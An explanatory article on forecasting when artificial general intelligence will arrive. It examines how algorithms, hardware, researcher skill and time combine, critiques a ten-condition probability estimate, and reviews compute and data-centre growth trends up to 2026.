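# Algorithms, Hardware, Human Skill and Time as Drivers of Early AI Arrival

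## The rule and its four drivers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters have tried for decades to predict when it will arrive, and many use a rule of thumb based on four drivers: better algorithms, better hardware, more skilled researchers and more elapsed time. Other things being equal, each driver makes it more likely that AGI has arrived by a given date. The four-part wording has no known author. It summarizes claims that researchers made separately over many years, most of them serious and one a joke.

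The rule applies only when other things are equal. If two worlds are identical except that chips cost half as much in one of them, the rule implies that AGI by 2035 is more likely in that world. The rule does not cover a world in which chips become cheap and governments respond by restricting large AI projects, because those two changes have opposite effects on the likelihood of early AGI. It also does not give the size of any effect.

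### What counts as arrival

AGI arrives when a system with the necessary abilities exists, even if only in a laboratory. *Timelines to Transformative AI* likewise distinguishes the existence of transformative AI, meaning AI capable of transforming society, from the transformation itself. The transformation would come only as people adopted the AI widely, which could take years.

Forecasters also use different thresholds, such as transformative AI, human-level AI and high-level machine intelligence, so their dates are not directly comparable. Some milestones are much narrower than AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents estimated when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median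 superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. These are not forecasts of AGI, because a model could pass that test and still be unable to run a clinical trial or negotiate a contract.

AI arrives early for a forecaster if it arrives within the first part of her own probability distribution, such as the first 10 or 25 per cent. Suppose she gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2045. She would consider AGI early in 2029 but not in 2045. A colleague who gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 would still consider it early in 2045.

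### What each driver covers

**Hardware** covers the price of computing, the number of chips and the money developers spend on them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, images or audio, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. A developer can get more computing from cheaper chips or from a larger budget. Both count as better hardware here, although chip prices can stop falling and budgets can stop growing for quite different reasons.

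**Algorithms** are the methods for designing, training and using AI models. They include architectures such as the transformer, which most leading models use and which helps a model weigh the relevant parts of its input. They also include training methods such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. After training, a developer can have a model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, or surround it with "scaffolding", software that gives it memory and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to later training stages and to extra computing at the time of use. Intermediate reasoning is an algorithmic advance that also consumes hardware, so the two drivers are hard to separate in practice.

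Some better methods do little to speed up first arrival. Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can make capable models very cheap. But the teacher must already exist, so distillation spreads abilities to more developers without directly advancing the best model.

**Human skill** means the number of researchers and their ability. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) points out that a government or company can buy more computing power, but hiring twice as many PhD-level researchers does not reliably produce twice as many theoretical advances. Research effort is therefore the number of researchers, adjusted for their ability and tools.

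**Time** is hard to separate from the other drivers. Logically, AGI is at least as likely to have arrived by 2040 as by 2035, because any arrival by 2035 is also an arrival by 2040. But most of the progress that comes with time comes through the other drivers, as chips get cheaper and students become researchers. A forecaster who credits those gains to hardware and skill and also to time counts them twice. Time's separate contribution is serial time, the time that successive steps take when more people or chips cannot shorten it. For example, developers refine a model after pre-training by alternating between further training and tests, and extra teams cannot usefully run the tenth round before anyone has seen the results of the ninth.

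Training data is not a separate driver in the rule, though many researchers treat it as one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency as the key drivers of progress so far. In the four-part scheme, data is spread across the drivers. Labelling and curating it takes human labour, while methods for filtering it and generating artificial examples count as algorithms. Larger training runs usually need more data, so better hardware helps a developer less once useful examples run out. Data is best treated as one of the "other things" that the rule holds equal, though it may not stay equal in practice.

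### Measuring computing work

Researchers count computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the model's training compute, the total computing work used to train it, is roughly 10^26 FLOP.

Before the run, the developer's researchers tested ideas on smaller models. These tests used experimental compute, say another 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It is not counted in the model's training compute, but without it the researchers might never have found the methods they used.

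Now suppose that methods have improved since 2023 so much that reaching a fixed level of performance takes one tenth of the compute it took then. Such a fall is algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year:

10^26 FLOP × 10 = 10^27 FLOP.

The chips performed 10^26 operations, but a developer using 2023 methods would have needed ten times as many to build an equally capable model. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, defines the term similarly. It compares an earlier, weaker model with a later, stronger one and asks how much more compute a team with the earlier algorithms would have needed to match the later model, if the team had about three months to adapt those algorithms.

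The multiplication assumes that only the product matters, so methods that are ten times better are worth exactly as much as ten times more training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adopts this symmetry but notes that it requires algorithmic progress to be "scale-free", meaning that it gives the same gain in small runs and large ones. A method might instead save nine tenths of the compute in a run of 10^26 FLOP but only half in a run of 10^22, and "ten times better" would then be meaningless without the size of the run. The paper lists this assumption among the weaknesses of current estimates and calls for measurements at several scales.

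*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the amount of research work that AI systems can do on the available chips, measured in human researchers. Using a growth rate from that model in the calculation above would mix two different quantities.

The distinction between training and experimental compute also matters for forecasts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as a product of experimental compute and assumes that experimental and training compute grow at similar rates. Under that assumption, a chip shortage slows progress in two ways, because developers train smaller models and discover fewer algorithmic improvements.

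### How researchers have formulated the rule

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, made an early attempt to put the drivers into one framework. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) complained that people made confident claims about the pace of AI without specifying their theories well enough to test. He proposed a model that would represent hardware, algorithms and human input together, and he described four links between hardware and software.

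Faster hardware often lets a given algorithm reach higher performance. With faster chips, researchers could train neural networks with more adjustable parameters on larger datasets in a reasonable time, and so solve harder problems. Software, in turn, can make more hardware useful, because methods that divide a job among many machines let researchers use more hardware than they otherwise could. Brundage's example is DistBelief, a system for training neural networks on large computing clusters.

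His third link is that algorithms and hardware can substitute for each other, at least over some range, because a more efficient algorithm on the same machine, or a faster machine running the same algorithm, does a task equally well in less time. Finally, more hardware speeds up the search for algorithms because researchers can run more experiments, and more varied ones, in a given period. Forecasters now call the hardware used this way experimental compute. Crediting all algorithmic gains to clever ideas therefore understates hardware's contribution.

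Brundage gave human input two roles. People design the algorithms, so a model of progress needs some measure of the scale and quality of their effort, such as research years adjusted for quality. This is the role that skill has in the rule. People also tune and operate particular systems, and he argued that getting the same result with less of this help indicates more progress. He cited a DeepMind program that learned a wide range of Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each one. A system that needs a graduate student to fit it to every new job has achieved less than one that a novice can use. This second role bears on whether AI has arrived, since an AI that performs well only under constant expert adjustment is not doing the intellectual work alone. Brundage added that the comparison holds only with other things equal, because extra human input sometimes helps people and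 machines do better work together.

His scheme was qualitative. He did not estimate the strength of any link, and he said researchers would have to gather data to do so.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had earlier made a broader list, in a chapter on whether human-level AI would lead to vastly superhuman AI. They named several things that could speed AI up, including more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, economic incentives and the advantage of being first. They also named things that could slow it down, including an end to Moore's law (the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the collapse of society and a loss of the will to build AI. They declined to assume that Moore's law would continue or that hardware trends determine progress in software. Several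 of their factors work through the four drivers, as when incentives attract researchers and help fund chips, but the rule holds social collapse and a loss of will constant.

AI researchers broadly accept that several inputs matter. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* puts the number of respondents to the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) at 2,778. Respondents to one question imagined that only half as much of one input had been available over the previous decade, and estimated how much AI progress would have been lost. The five inputs were researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on datasets, funding and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have hurt most and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have hurt least, but they judged the loss substantial in every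 case. These are opinions about a hypothetical past, and they are rather shaky. So many people answered "0%" or "100%" that the survey's organisers suspected some had misunderstood the question. The answers are better evidence for the direction of the rule, that more of these inputs means faster progress, than for any ranking of the drivers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He called this "Moore's Law of Mad Science". If "destroy the world" is changed to "build AGI", the joke states most of the rule. Time stands in for the accumulation of better tools and methods, which lowers the skill a builder needs. At the joke's rate, fifteen years of progress make up for ten points of IQ.

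### Direction and date

The joke gives no starting point, so even someone who knew the law was exactly true could not tell from it when the danger would become acute. A commenter on Schneier on Security (2015), a computer security blog, tried to work out a date and had to take a typical IQ of 114 from elsewhere. The commenter concluded that a dog would be able to destroy the world in about thirty years.

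The four-part rule has the same limitation. It says only that improving one driver, while the others stay fixed, makes AGI by a given date more likely. Forecasting a date also requires knowing, among other things, each driver's present level, how fast it will change and how the drivers combine. In a study of AI timelines that he last updated in 2016, Muehlhauser argued that capabilities such as the amount of computation a dollar will buy are probably easier to forecast than the particular technology that will deliver them. But even a perfect forecast of computing power would leave open how much effective compute would suffice for AGI. Yudkowsky has raised this objection to dated forecasts, and the researcher Carl Shulman has replied to it.

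If the developer has 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and this figure grows tenfold every two years, it will reach a requirement of 10^30 FLOP in six years and one of 10^36 FLOP in eighteen. Two forecasters who agree about every chip price, algorithm and researcher could therefore still differ by twelve years because they guessed different compute requirements, which nobody has measured.

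## How the drivers combine, and what makes early arrival more likely

The case for the rule has four steps:

1. More than one combination of computing power, methods and research effort would be enough to build AGI.
2. More of any input never moves a developer further from AGI.
3. The inputs are growing.
4. So the probability that AGI has arrived by a fixed date rises with each input, and it is higher for later dates.

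If extra chips never do harm, adding them cannot lower the probability that AGI arrives by a given date, such as 2035. AGI would still arrive by then in every possible future where it would have arrived without them, and it might also arrive in some futures where the developer would otherwise have fallen just short. The probability therefore rises if there was any chance of such a near miss, and there nearly always is, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires.

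That comparison is between two worlds at the same date, so growth in the inputs plays no part in it. Growth explains why time helps, because if the inputs keep growing, developers in 2040 will have more to work with than developers in 2035.

### Testing the premises

The premise that several combinations of these drivers would suffice is plausible but hard to prove. Turchin (2021) defends a strong version of it in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, arguing that even with almost no new ideas, better hardware would eventually let researchers scan a human brain and run a working model of it. Someone who thinks AGI depends on one missing idea would reply that better hardware cannot replace that idea.

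People who have thought hard about whether existing algorithms could produce AGI with enough computing power and data disagree widely. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer, who managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who was a research engineer at OpenAI, argue that current algorithms lack something fundamental. In public discussion of the paper, a critic imagined a training run of 10^50 FLOP, a physically impossible amount, on all the data people have ever produced and every computer game. The critic thought this would have a 50 per cent chance of producing AGI with 2013 methods and perhaps 80 per cent with 2023 methods. Sanders put the chance that it would work on the first attempt at 0.0 per cent, to the nearest tenth.

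If one idea is indispensable, a weaker form of the rule still holds. Extra chips would not help until someone had the idea, but they would not delay it either. Extra researchers would make someone more likely to have it.

The premise that more of any driver never hurts seems almost trivial, because a developer can leave spare chips switched off. Turchin relies on it when he argues that hardware forecasts are conservative because better algorithms can only shorten the wait. His conclusion holds if today's algorithms would be good enough for AGI on the forecast hardware. Otherwise, AGI could arrive long after the hardware does.

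Extra resources can also go to the wrong approach. OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm with 302 neurons, had a complete map of the worm's neural connections. Its leaders expected success by 2014, or 2020 at the latest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that the simulated worm still could not crawl or eat by 2023. A failed approach does not usually make the right one harder to find, but a fashionable approach can draw students and money away from its rivals. Turchin names symbolic methods, genetic algorithms and brain modelling among the fields that have had little attention while neural networks have done well.

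Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also describe futures in which fast progress causes delay. If the cost of a trillion-dollar training run is halving every year, investors may keep putting it off. Or an early, expensive AGI might improve computer hardware so quickly that everyone waits five to ten years for better chips instead of building today's. These cases do not contradict the rule, because it assumes constant spending, but in practice one driver can set back another.

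Finally, growth may stop because chip improvements can run into physical limits and budgets can run out. Turchin notes that the world has only about 25 million programmers, which caps the growth in AI researchers. If growth stopped, the inputs would stay at the level they had reached, and researchers could still find the missing piece with the chips they had. But the hazard (the chance that AGI arrives in the next year if it has not yet arrived) would probably be lower than under continued growth.

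### Substitutes and complements

How much each driver helps depends on whether the others can make up for a shortage of it. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can replace some of the other, as with two brands of chip. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with a chip and its power supply.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing developer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If it is zero, the developer needs the inputs in fixed proportions whatever they cost, and if it is very high, the developer buys whichever is cheaper. Economists have begun to measure it for researchers and computing power.

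Forecasters combine inputs in three main ways. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency both equal 1 today, and a developer later has 100,000 times the compute but only 10 times the efficiency.

Suppose a developer's inputs multiply, as they do in effective compute, and together give her a millionfold gain. If AGI requires that much, she has reached it, with abundant compute making up for mediocre algorithms. The elasticity of substitution in this case is one.

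Under a weakest-link rule, the elasticity of substitution between inputs is zero, so only the scarcer input counts. If AGI requires a thousandfold gain in each input, a developer with a 100,000-fold gain in compute but only a tenfold gain in the other input is still short by a factor of 100, and another tenfold increase in compute would not help.

The remaining form is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as a thousandfold gain in compute, a thousandfold gain in efficiency and no war that halts the work. For the two inputs, it gives the same result as the weakest-link rule, but it can also include things that have no quantity. A forecaster assigns each condition a probability and multiplies the probabilities. This is easy to confuse with multiplying inputs, but it has nearly the opposite effect, because a high probability for one condition can't make up for a low probability for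 another, and each added condition can only lower the total.

How the drivers combine probably depends on how much of each is available. For a well-equipped laboratory, doubling the number of chips may help as much as doubling the efficiency of its algorithms. But a laboratory with a million chips and nobody who knows how to train a model is limited by its lack of skill, and more chips would not help it.

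### An illustrative timetable

The following figures are illustrative and not a forecast. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If the two multiply, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, which is log₁₀ 15 = 1.18 orders of magnitude. Suppose also that AGI requires six orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers have now. Then:

6 ÷ 1.18 = 5.1 years.

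If compute grows by only the square root of five each year, about 2.24 times, combined growth falls to 6.7 times a year, or 0.83 orders of magnitude, and the gap takes 7.3 years to close. Halving compute's growth on a logarithmic scale therefore adds 2.2 years, rather than the 5.1 it would add if the other driver's growth were also halved.

With fast compute growth, a breakthrough that makes algorithms ten times better overnight would close one of the six orders of magnitude at once. That would save 1 ÷ 1.18 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months, because normal progress at that pace covers 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. One-off gains save more time when other progress is slower, so with slow compute growth the same breakthrough would save more than 14 months.

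The form of combination changes these answers. Suppose instead that each input must separately gain three orders of magnitude.

| Case | Years if inputs multiply | Years if each must gain three orders |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5x a year, efficiency 3x | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Compute growth slows to √5 a year | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| One-off tenfold gain in algorithms | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| One-off tenfold gain in compute | 4.3 | 6.3 |

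In the right-hand column algorithms are the slower input, so the breakthrough in algorithms saves two years and the extra compute saves nothing.

These calculations also assume that the drivers grow independently, but a shortage of compute can slow algorithmic progress too. If efficiency growth slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, to a factor of √3 (about 1.7) a year, the six orders of magnitude would take 10.2 years instead of 7.3.

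To turn a timetable into a probability, the forecaster has to assign probabilities to different sizes of the gap. If she thinks the gap is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and twelve orders of magnitude, fast compute growth covers 5.9 of them in five years and gives a 49 per cent chance of AGI by then. Slow compute growth covers 4.1 and gives a 34 per cent chance. The tenfold breakthrough adds about 8 percentage points in either case.

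### Why the early dates depend on correlation

Early arrival usually requires several things to go well, so its probability depends on whether they tend to go well together. Suppose compute and algorithms each have a 50 per cent chance of fast growth, and AGI arrives early only if both grow fast. The chance of early arrival is then 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5) if the two are independent, but 50 per cent if they always move together, even though the chance of fast growth in each is the same.

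With four drivers the difference is much larger. Four independent coin tosses all come up heads 6 per cent of the time, while four coins glued together do so 50 per cent of the time. A forecaster would therefore consider early arrival very unlikely if they assumed the drivers were independent, but as likely as not if they assumed perfect correlation.

Correlation also makes very late dates more likely. When the two drivers move together, the chance that both are slow rises from 25 to 50 per cent, and the cases where one is fast and the other slow disappear. The distribution of arrival dates widens at both ends, though its median may hardly change. Forecasters who report only a median can therefore hide a large disagreement about the next few years.

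If fast growth in either driver would be enough, however, the chance of early arrival is 75 per cent when the drivers are independent and only 50 per cent when they are perfectly correlated, because independent drivers allow one to grow fast even when the other does not. Correlation therefore makes early arrival more likely when the drivers are complements and less likely when they are substitutes.

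The drivers are probably somewhat positively correlated, because a boom in AI investment pays for both chips and researchers, and more chips allow more experiments, which improve the algorithms. They can also be negatively correlated, as when a chip shortage pushes researchers to look for methods that need less computing power. Complete independence is the least likely possibility, though forecasters often assume it because it makes the arithmetic easy.

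### Ten conditions and a probability of 0.4 per cent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose judges gave AGI a 10 to 45 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. They broke the question into ten events and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The running product below comes from multiplying their figures.

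| Event | By 2043 | Running product | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | not applicable |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | 90% |
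| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | 90% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
| A depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | 98% |

The resulting probability of transformative AGI is 0.4 per cent by 2043 and 41 per cent by 2100. Transformative AGI here means AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at scale and at or below the cost of human labour. That is a much higher threshold than a capable system in a laboratory.

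They give algorithms 60 per cent because progress had been quick, but AI still handled unusual situations badly and nobody could say exactly what was missing. The 40 per cent for learning speed reflects the time people need to learn by doing. An AI chef that must bake a hundred soufflés one after another, improving each time, cannot do it faster than a human chef. If AGIs had to learn every profession this way, systems invented shortly before 2043 would not be qualified chemists and lawyers until about 2073. Realistic simulations, huge recordings of people at work, or many copies learning in parallel could shorten the process, but the authors think these methods will probably not succeed across the whole economy by 2043.

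The 16 per cent estimate for running costs lowers the total most. They estimate that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, and that this much computing would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. Reaching $25 an hour would require a reduction of about five orders of magnitude. They give chips a 98 per cent chance of becoming at least ten times more cost-effective and a 48 per cent chance of improving at least a hundredfold. For the computing an AGI needs, they spread probability evenly over ten steps, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more.

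Hardware and algorithms can substitute for each other within this step, although every step on the overall list must still succeed. An AGI that needs a ten-thousandth of a brain's computation is affordable on chips only ten times better. The estimate for this step comes from multiplying the two sets of probabilities, which treats chip progress and software efficiency as independent. If the best chips always coincided with the most efficient algorithms, the same figures would give 20 per cent instead of 16. The coarse intervals in the estimates matter more, because the 16 per cent counts every combination that costs almost exactly $25 as a failure, and those combinations account for about another 10 percentage points.

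#### Objections and replies

The authors concede that a framework with ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number. They say a forecaster can go wrong by overlooking alternative routes to the goal, or by estimating the probability of each step without fully assuming that the earlier steps have been achieved. Their example is Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of the Republican nomination by treating it as six stages at 50 per cent each. A candidate who has survived five stages probably has a better than 50 per cent chance of surviving the sixth.

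Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy, and critics of the paper accused its authors of committing it. Correlation by itself does not prove the charge. The formula

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

is exact however closely A and B are related. The authors say they did adjust for the earlier steps, for instance by assuming that a world close to transformative AGI builds chip factories far faster than today's. They point to the 41 per cent for 2100 as evidence that the method can give high numbers. For readers who think several events stand or fall together, they recommend keeping the least likely one and setting the others to 100 per cent.

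Writing the formula is easier than imagining the world that each conditional probability assumes. One critic pointed out that the 30 per cent risk of derailment by war depends largely on Taiwan's importance to chip production, which would probably be smaller in a world that had already expanded production massively. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might have relied too much on where factories are today.

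The same critic objected that the list includes events that could delay AGI but none that could hasten it. He added three: an international race, breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5 per cent probability raises the total from 0.4 to about 14 per cent, and even 1 per cent each raises it to around 3 per cent. Sanders agreed that it was very reasonable to include them. The critic admitted that if AGI would otherwise arrive decades after 2043, getting it by then is much harder than preventing it.

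One critic made the deeper objection that many of the ten events are not necessary for AGI. More compute can largely make up for worse algorithms, and vice versa, so whether "the algorithms" exist may depend on how much compute is available. A war or a slow learning process makes AGI harder without ruling it out, and an unexpectedly good algorithm could make up for the setback. The critic compared the method to saying that the sum of five random quantities has a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, because each of the five has to be above average, when the chance is actually 1 in 2.

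Sanders replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, and that its 70 per cent for war is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace. This clarifies the number but does not fully answer the objection. Even if the conditional probabilities were perfect, their product would be the chance that all ten events happen, which is the chance of AGI only if AGI requires all ten. Whether a delay matters also depends on how much spare time the other drivers leave before 2043.

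The paper is a reminder that cheap, universal automation needs more than good software, but it is weaker evidence about AGI in the laboratory. Under its method, anyone who thinks an event is unnecessary should set that event's probability to 100 per cent. Doing so for running costs, robots and mass production gives about a 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2043, with the other seven estimates unchanged.

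### Hardware or insight as the limit

Progress on whichever driver is holding AGI back would bring its arrival forward most. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a talk that he and Carl Shulman gave on this point. They used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly produces still more capable AI.

If hardware is the limit, researchers already know roughly what to do and are waiting for a big enough machine. They build the first human-level AI as soon as they have enough computing power, and it uses nearly all of it. They cannot run many copies, so at first, progress after that is no faster than hardware growth.

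If insight is the limit, hardware becomes powerful enough to run an AI before researchers find the right idea, and it keeps improving while they search. When somebody finds the idea, there is a "hardware overhang", far more computing power than one AI needs. At the illustrative rate of fivefold growth a year, if the idea came four years after there was enough computing power for one AI, there would be enough for 625 copies. AI could then improve very suddenly.

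Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, and pessimists a late and sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue for one. They expect the first AGIs to be expensive and unreliable, and the change that follows to be slow, because they think the brain's computing power is very hard to match. If AGI requires enough computing power, hardware can still be the limiting factor in a late transition. Sandberg's view that an early transition would be gradual assumes that affordable human-level hardware is not far away.

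He leaned towards insight as the real limit. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. He suspected that the key steps had to happen in sequence, so 10,000 people working for a year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

Turchin treats the search for ideas differently. If a crucial idea can occur to any researcher at random, having ten times as many researchers makes it about ten times as likely to occur in a given year, as long as the yearly chance is small. He estimated that the field was growing about tenfold a decade, and that a century of research at a constant size would then fit into 10 to 15 years. Growth at that rate gives about 14 years, which agrees with his estimate. But the calculation treats a thousand people working for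 one year as equal to one person working for a thousand years, which Sandberg denied. Turchin also noted that returns diminish as researchers become unable to read every paper, and that many ideas behind recent successes dated from the 1990s but could not be tested until the hardware was available.

### Planning by the earliest tenth

Turchin's main argument is that people should plan for the early part of the distribution of arrival dates. An engineer who wants to keep a bridge safe needs to know the earliest date it might collapse, not the average date. Likewise, if researchers finish their safety work by the median date for dangerous AI, they have a 50 per cent chance of being too late. Turchin therefore plans by the date when the probability of dangerous AI reaches 10 per cent, which he puts before 2030. Elsewhere he uses a stricter limit of 5 per cent.

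The paper's argument for planning early is stronger than its evidence for when AI will arrive. That evidence comes from hardware trends, the growth of neural networks, expert surveys, historical patterns of acceleration and a statistical argument about where observers are likely to be in the history of AI research. The paper describes the statistical argument as speculation. The sources are also only partly independent, because experts see the same hardware trends before they answer surveys, so agreement among the sources is weaker evidence than it appears.

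Turchin used a survey of AI researchers to calculate a 5 per cent chance of AGI by 2022 and almost 15 per cent by 2030. AGI did not arrive by 2022, which is consistent with that forecast but lowers the chance of arrival by 2030. Without other new evidence, that chance falls to (15 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), or about 10.5 per cent.

Planning for the earliest tenth can lead to rushed measures. Turchin warns that such measures, such as a quick attempt to ban AI, would probably fail and could damage slower work with a better chance of success. A sensible planner would prepare for early arrival without giving up on projects that will help only if AGI comes later.

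The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of percentile. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders infer from their 0.4 per cent estimate that the basic problems of AI safety will not become pressing within twenty years. Turchin's "dangerous AI" only has to be able to cause a global catastrophe, for example by helping someone design a virus. It need not be cheap, run robots or do most jobs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that cost hardly matters for a task an AI has to perform only once, so the conditions that make their estimate so low offer little reassurance about that kind of AI.

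## Hardware: cheaper chips, larger spending and physical limits

The fivefold yearly growth in compute in the illustrative timetable is close to the real figure. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate since 2020 for the training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time. At that rate, training compute doubles every 5.2 months. Chips have improved much more slowly, and most of the growth has come from developers buying more of them and running them for longer.

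### How the growth breaks down

A model's training compute is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × length of the run × share of peak speed achieved

The share matters because chips spend some of every run waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI used 63 models released since 2018, all among the ten largest when they came out, to estimate how fast each part grew.

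| Part | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x |
| Length of the run | 1.53x |
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41x |
| Share of peak speed achieved | about 1.1x |

The growth rates in the top three rows multiply to 3.6 times a year, while training compute grew 4.2 times a year. The figures differ because developers disclose different details for different models. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips contributed about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs about a third and faster chips the rest. The estimated growth in the share of peak speed achieved is based on only 22 models and is compatible with no growth. This share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a developer who already achieves 40 per cent, a common assumption, can gain at most another factor of 2.5.

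The growth in total computing performance can also be split into growth in spending on chips and growth in performance per dollar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and measures trends in the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Each year, performance grew by a factor of 2.5, hardware cost by 1.9 and power needs by 2.0. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage varies by company, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's.

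Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives growth of about 1.3 times a year in performance per dollar. Training runs also grew about 1.4 times longer each year. If the share of peak speed stayed constant, the parts multiply like this:

1.9 (money) × 1.3 (performance per dollar) × 1.4 (length of run) = 3.5 times a year

Spending grew fastest and accounts for about half the total growth on a logarithmic scale. The total is lower than 4.2 because it includes government machines, which grew more slowly. The leading company-owned systems grew threefold a year, counting the move to faster, less precise arithmetic, and 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2.

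Epoch AI reports that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. That figure already includes the effect of longer training runs, which cost more because they use the chips for longer. Multiplying it by the growth in run length would therefore count the extra months twice. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by 3.5 gives 1.43, so a dollar of training buys about 43 per cent more compute each year.

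### Chip prices and data centres in 2026

Chip prices point to a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest AI chip company. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as its P100 did in 2016, but is roughly 200 times as fast.

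These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, so real gains may differ. They also depend on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e chip offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' prices rather than Nvidia's. Competition could therefore make computing cheaper even if chips stopped improving.

Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from roughly six in 2023. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing hardware. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. About 80 per cent of the data center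 estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Colossus 2 leads in computing capacity, with the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030, when the leading supercomputer would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts (GW) of power. On that schedule, the leader would need 1 GW and match the computing power of a million H100s in June 2027. The largest sites passed both levels by November 2026. The comparison is rough because the projection is for a single supercomputer, while a data centre may split its chips among many jobs. Even so, construction has clearly not fallen behind the trend.

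Training compute is much harder to check. Developers of closed models keep the details secret, and most such models released in 2026 have no public compute estimate. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold growth would imply a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year later. Satellite images show that developers have enough chips for such a run, but not whether any of them has done one.

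### Training, experiments and running models

Developers use chips to train models, test ideas and run finished models. Extra chips affect the arrival of AGI differently for each use.

Chips for the final training run determine how large a model the developer can build with its existing methods. If those methods are good enough, more training compute can produce AGI directly. Chips for experiments help developers find better methods, which matter only once they are used in a later model. Running models for customers contributes least to the first arrival of AGI, since one working copy in a laboratory would count as arrival, but it earns money for more chips. Developers also run models to generate training data and to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning, so running a model is sometimes part of training one.

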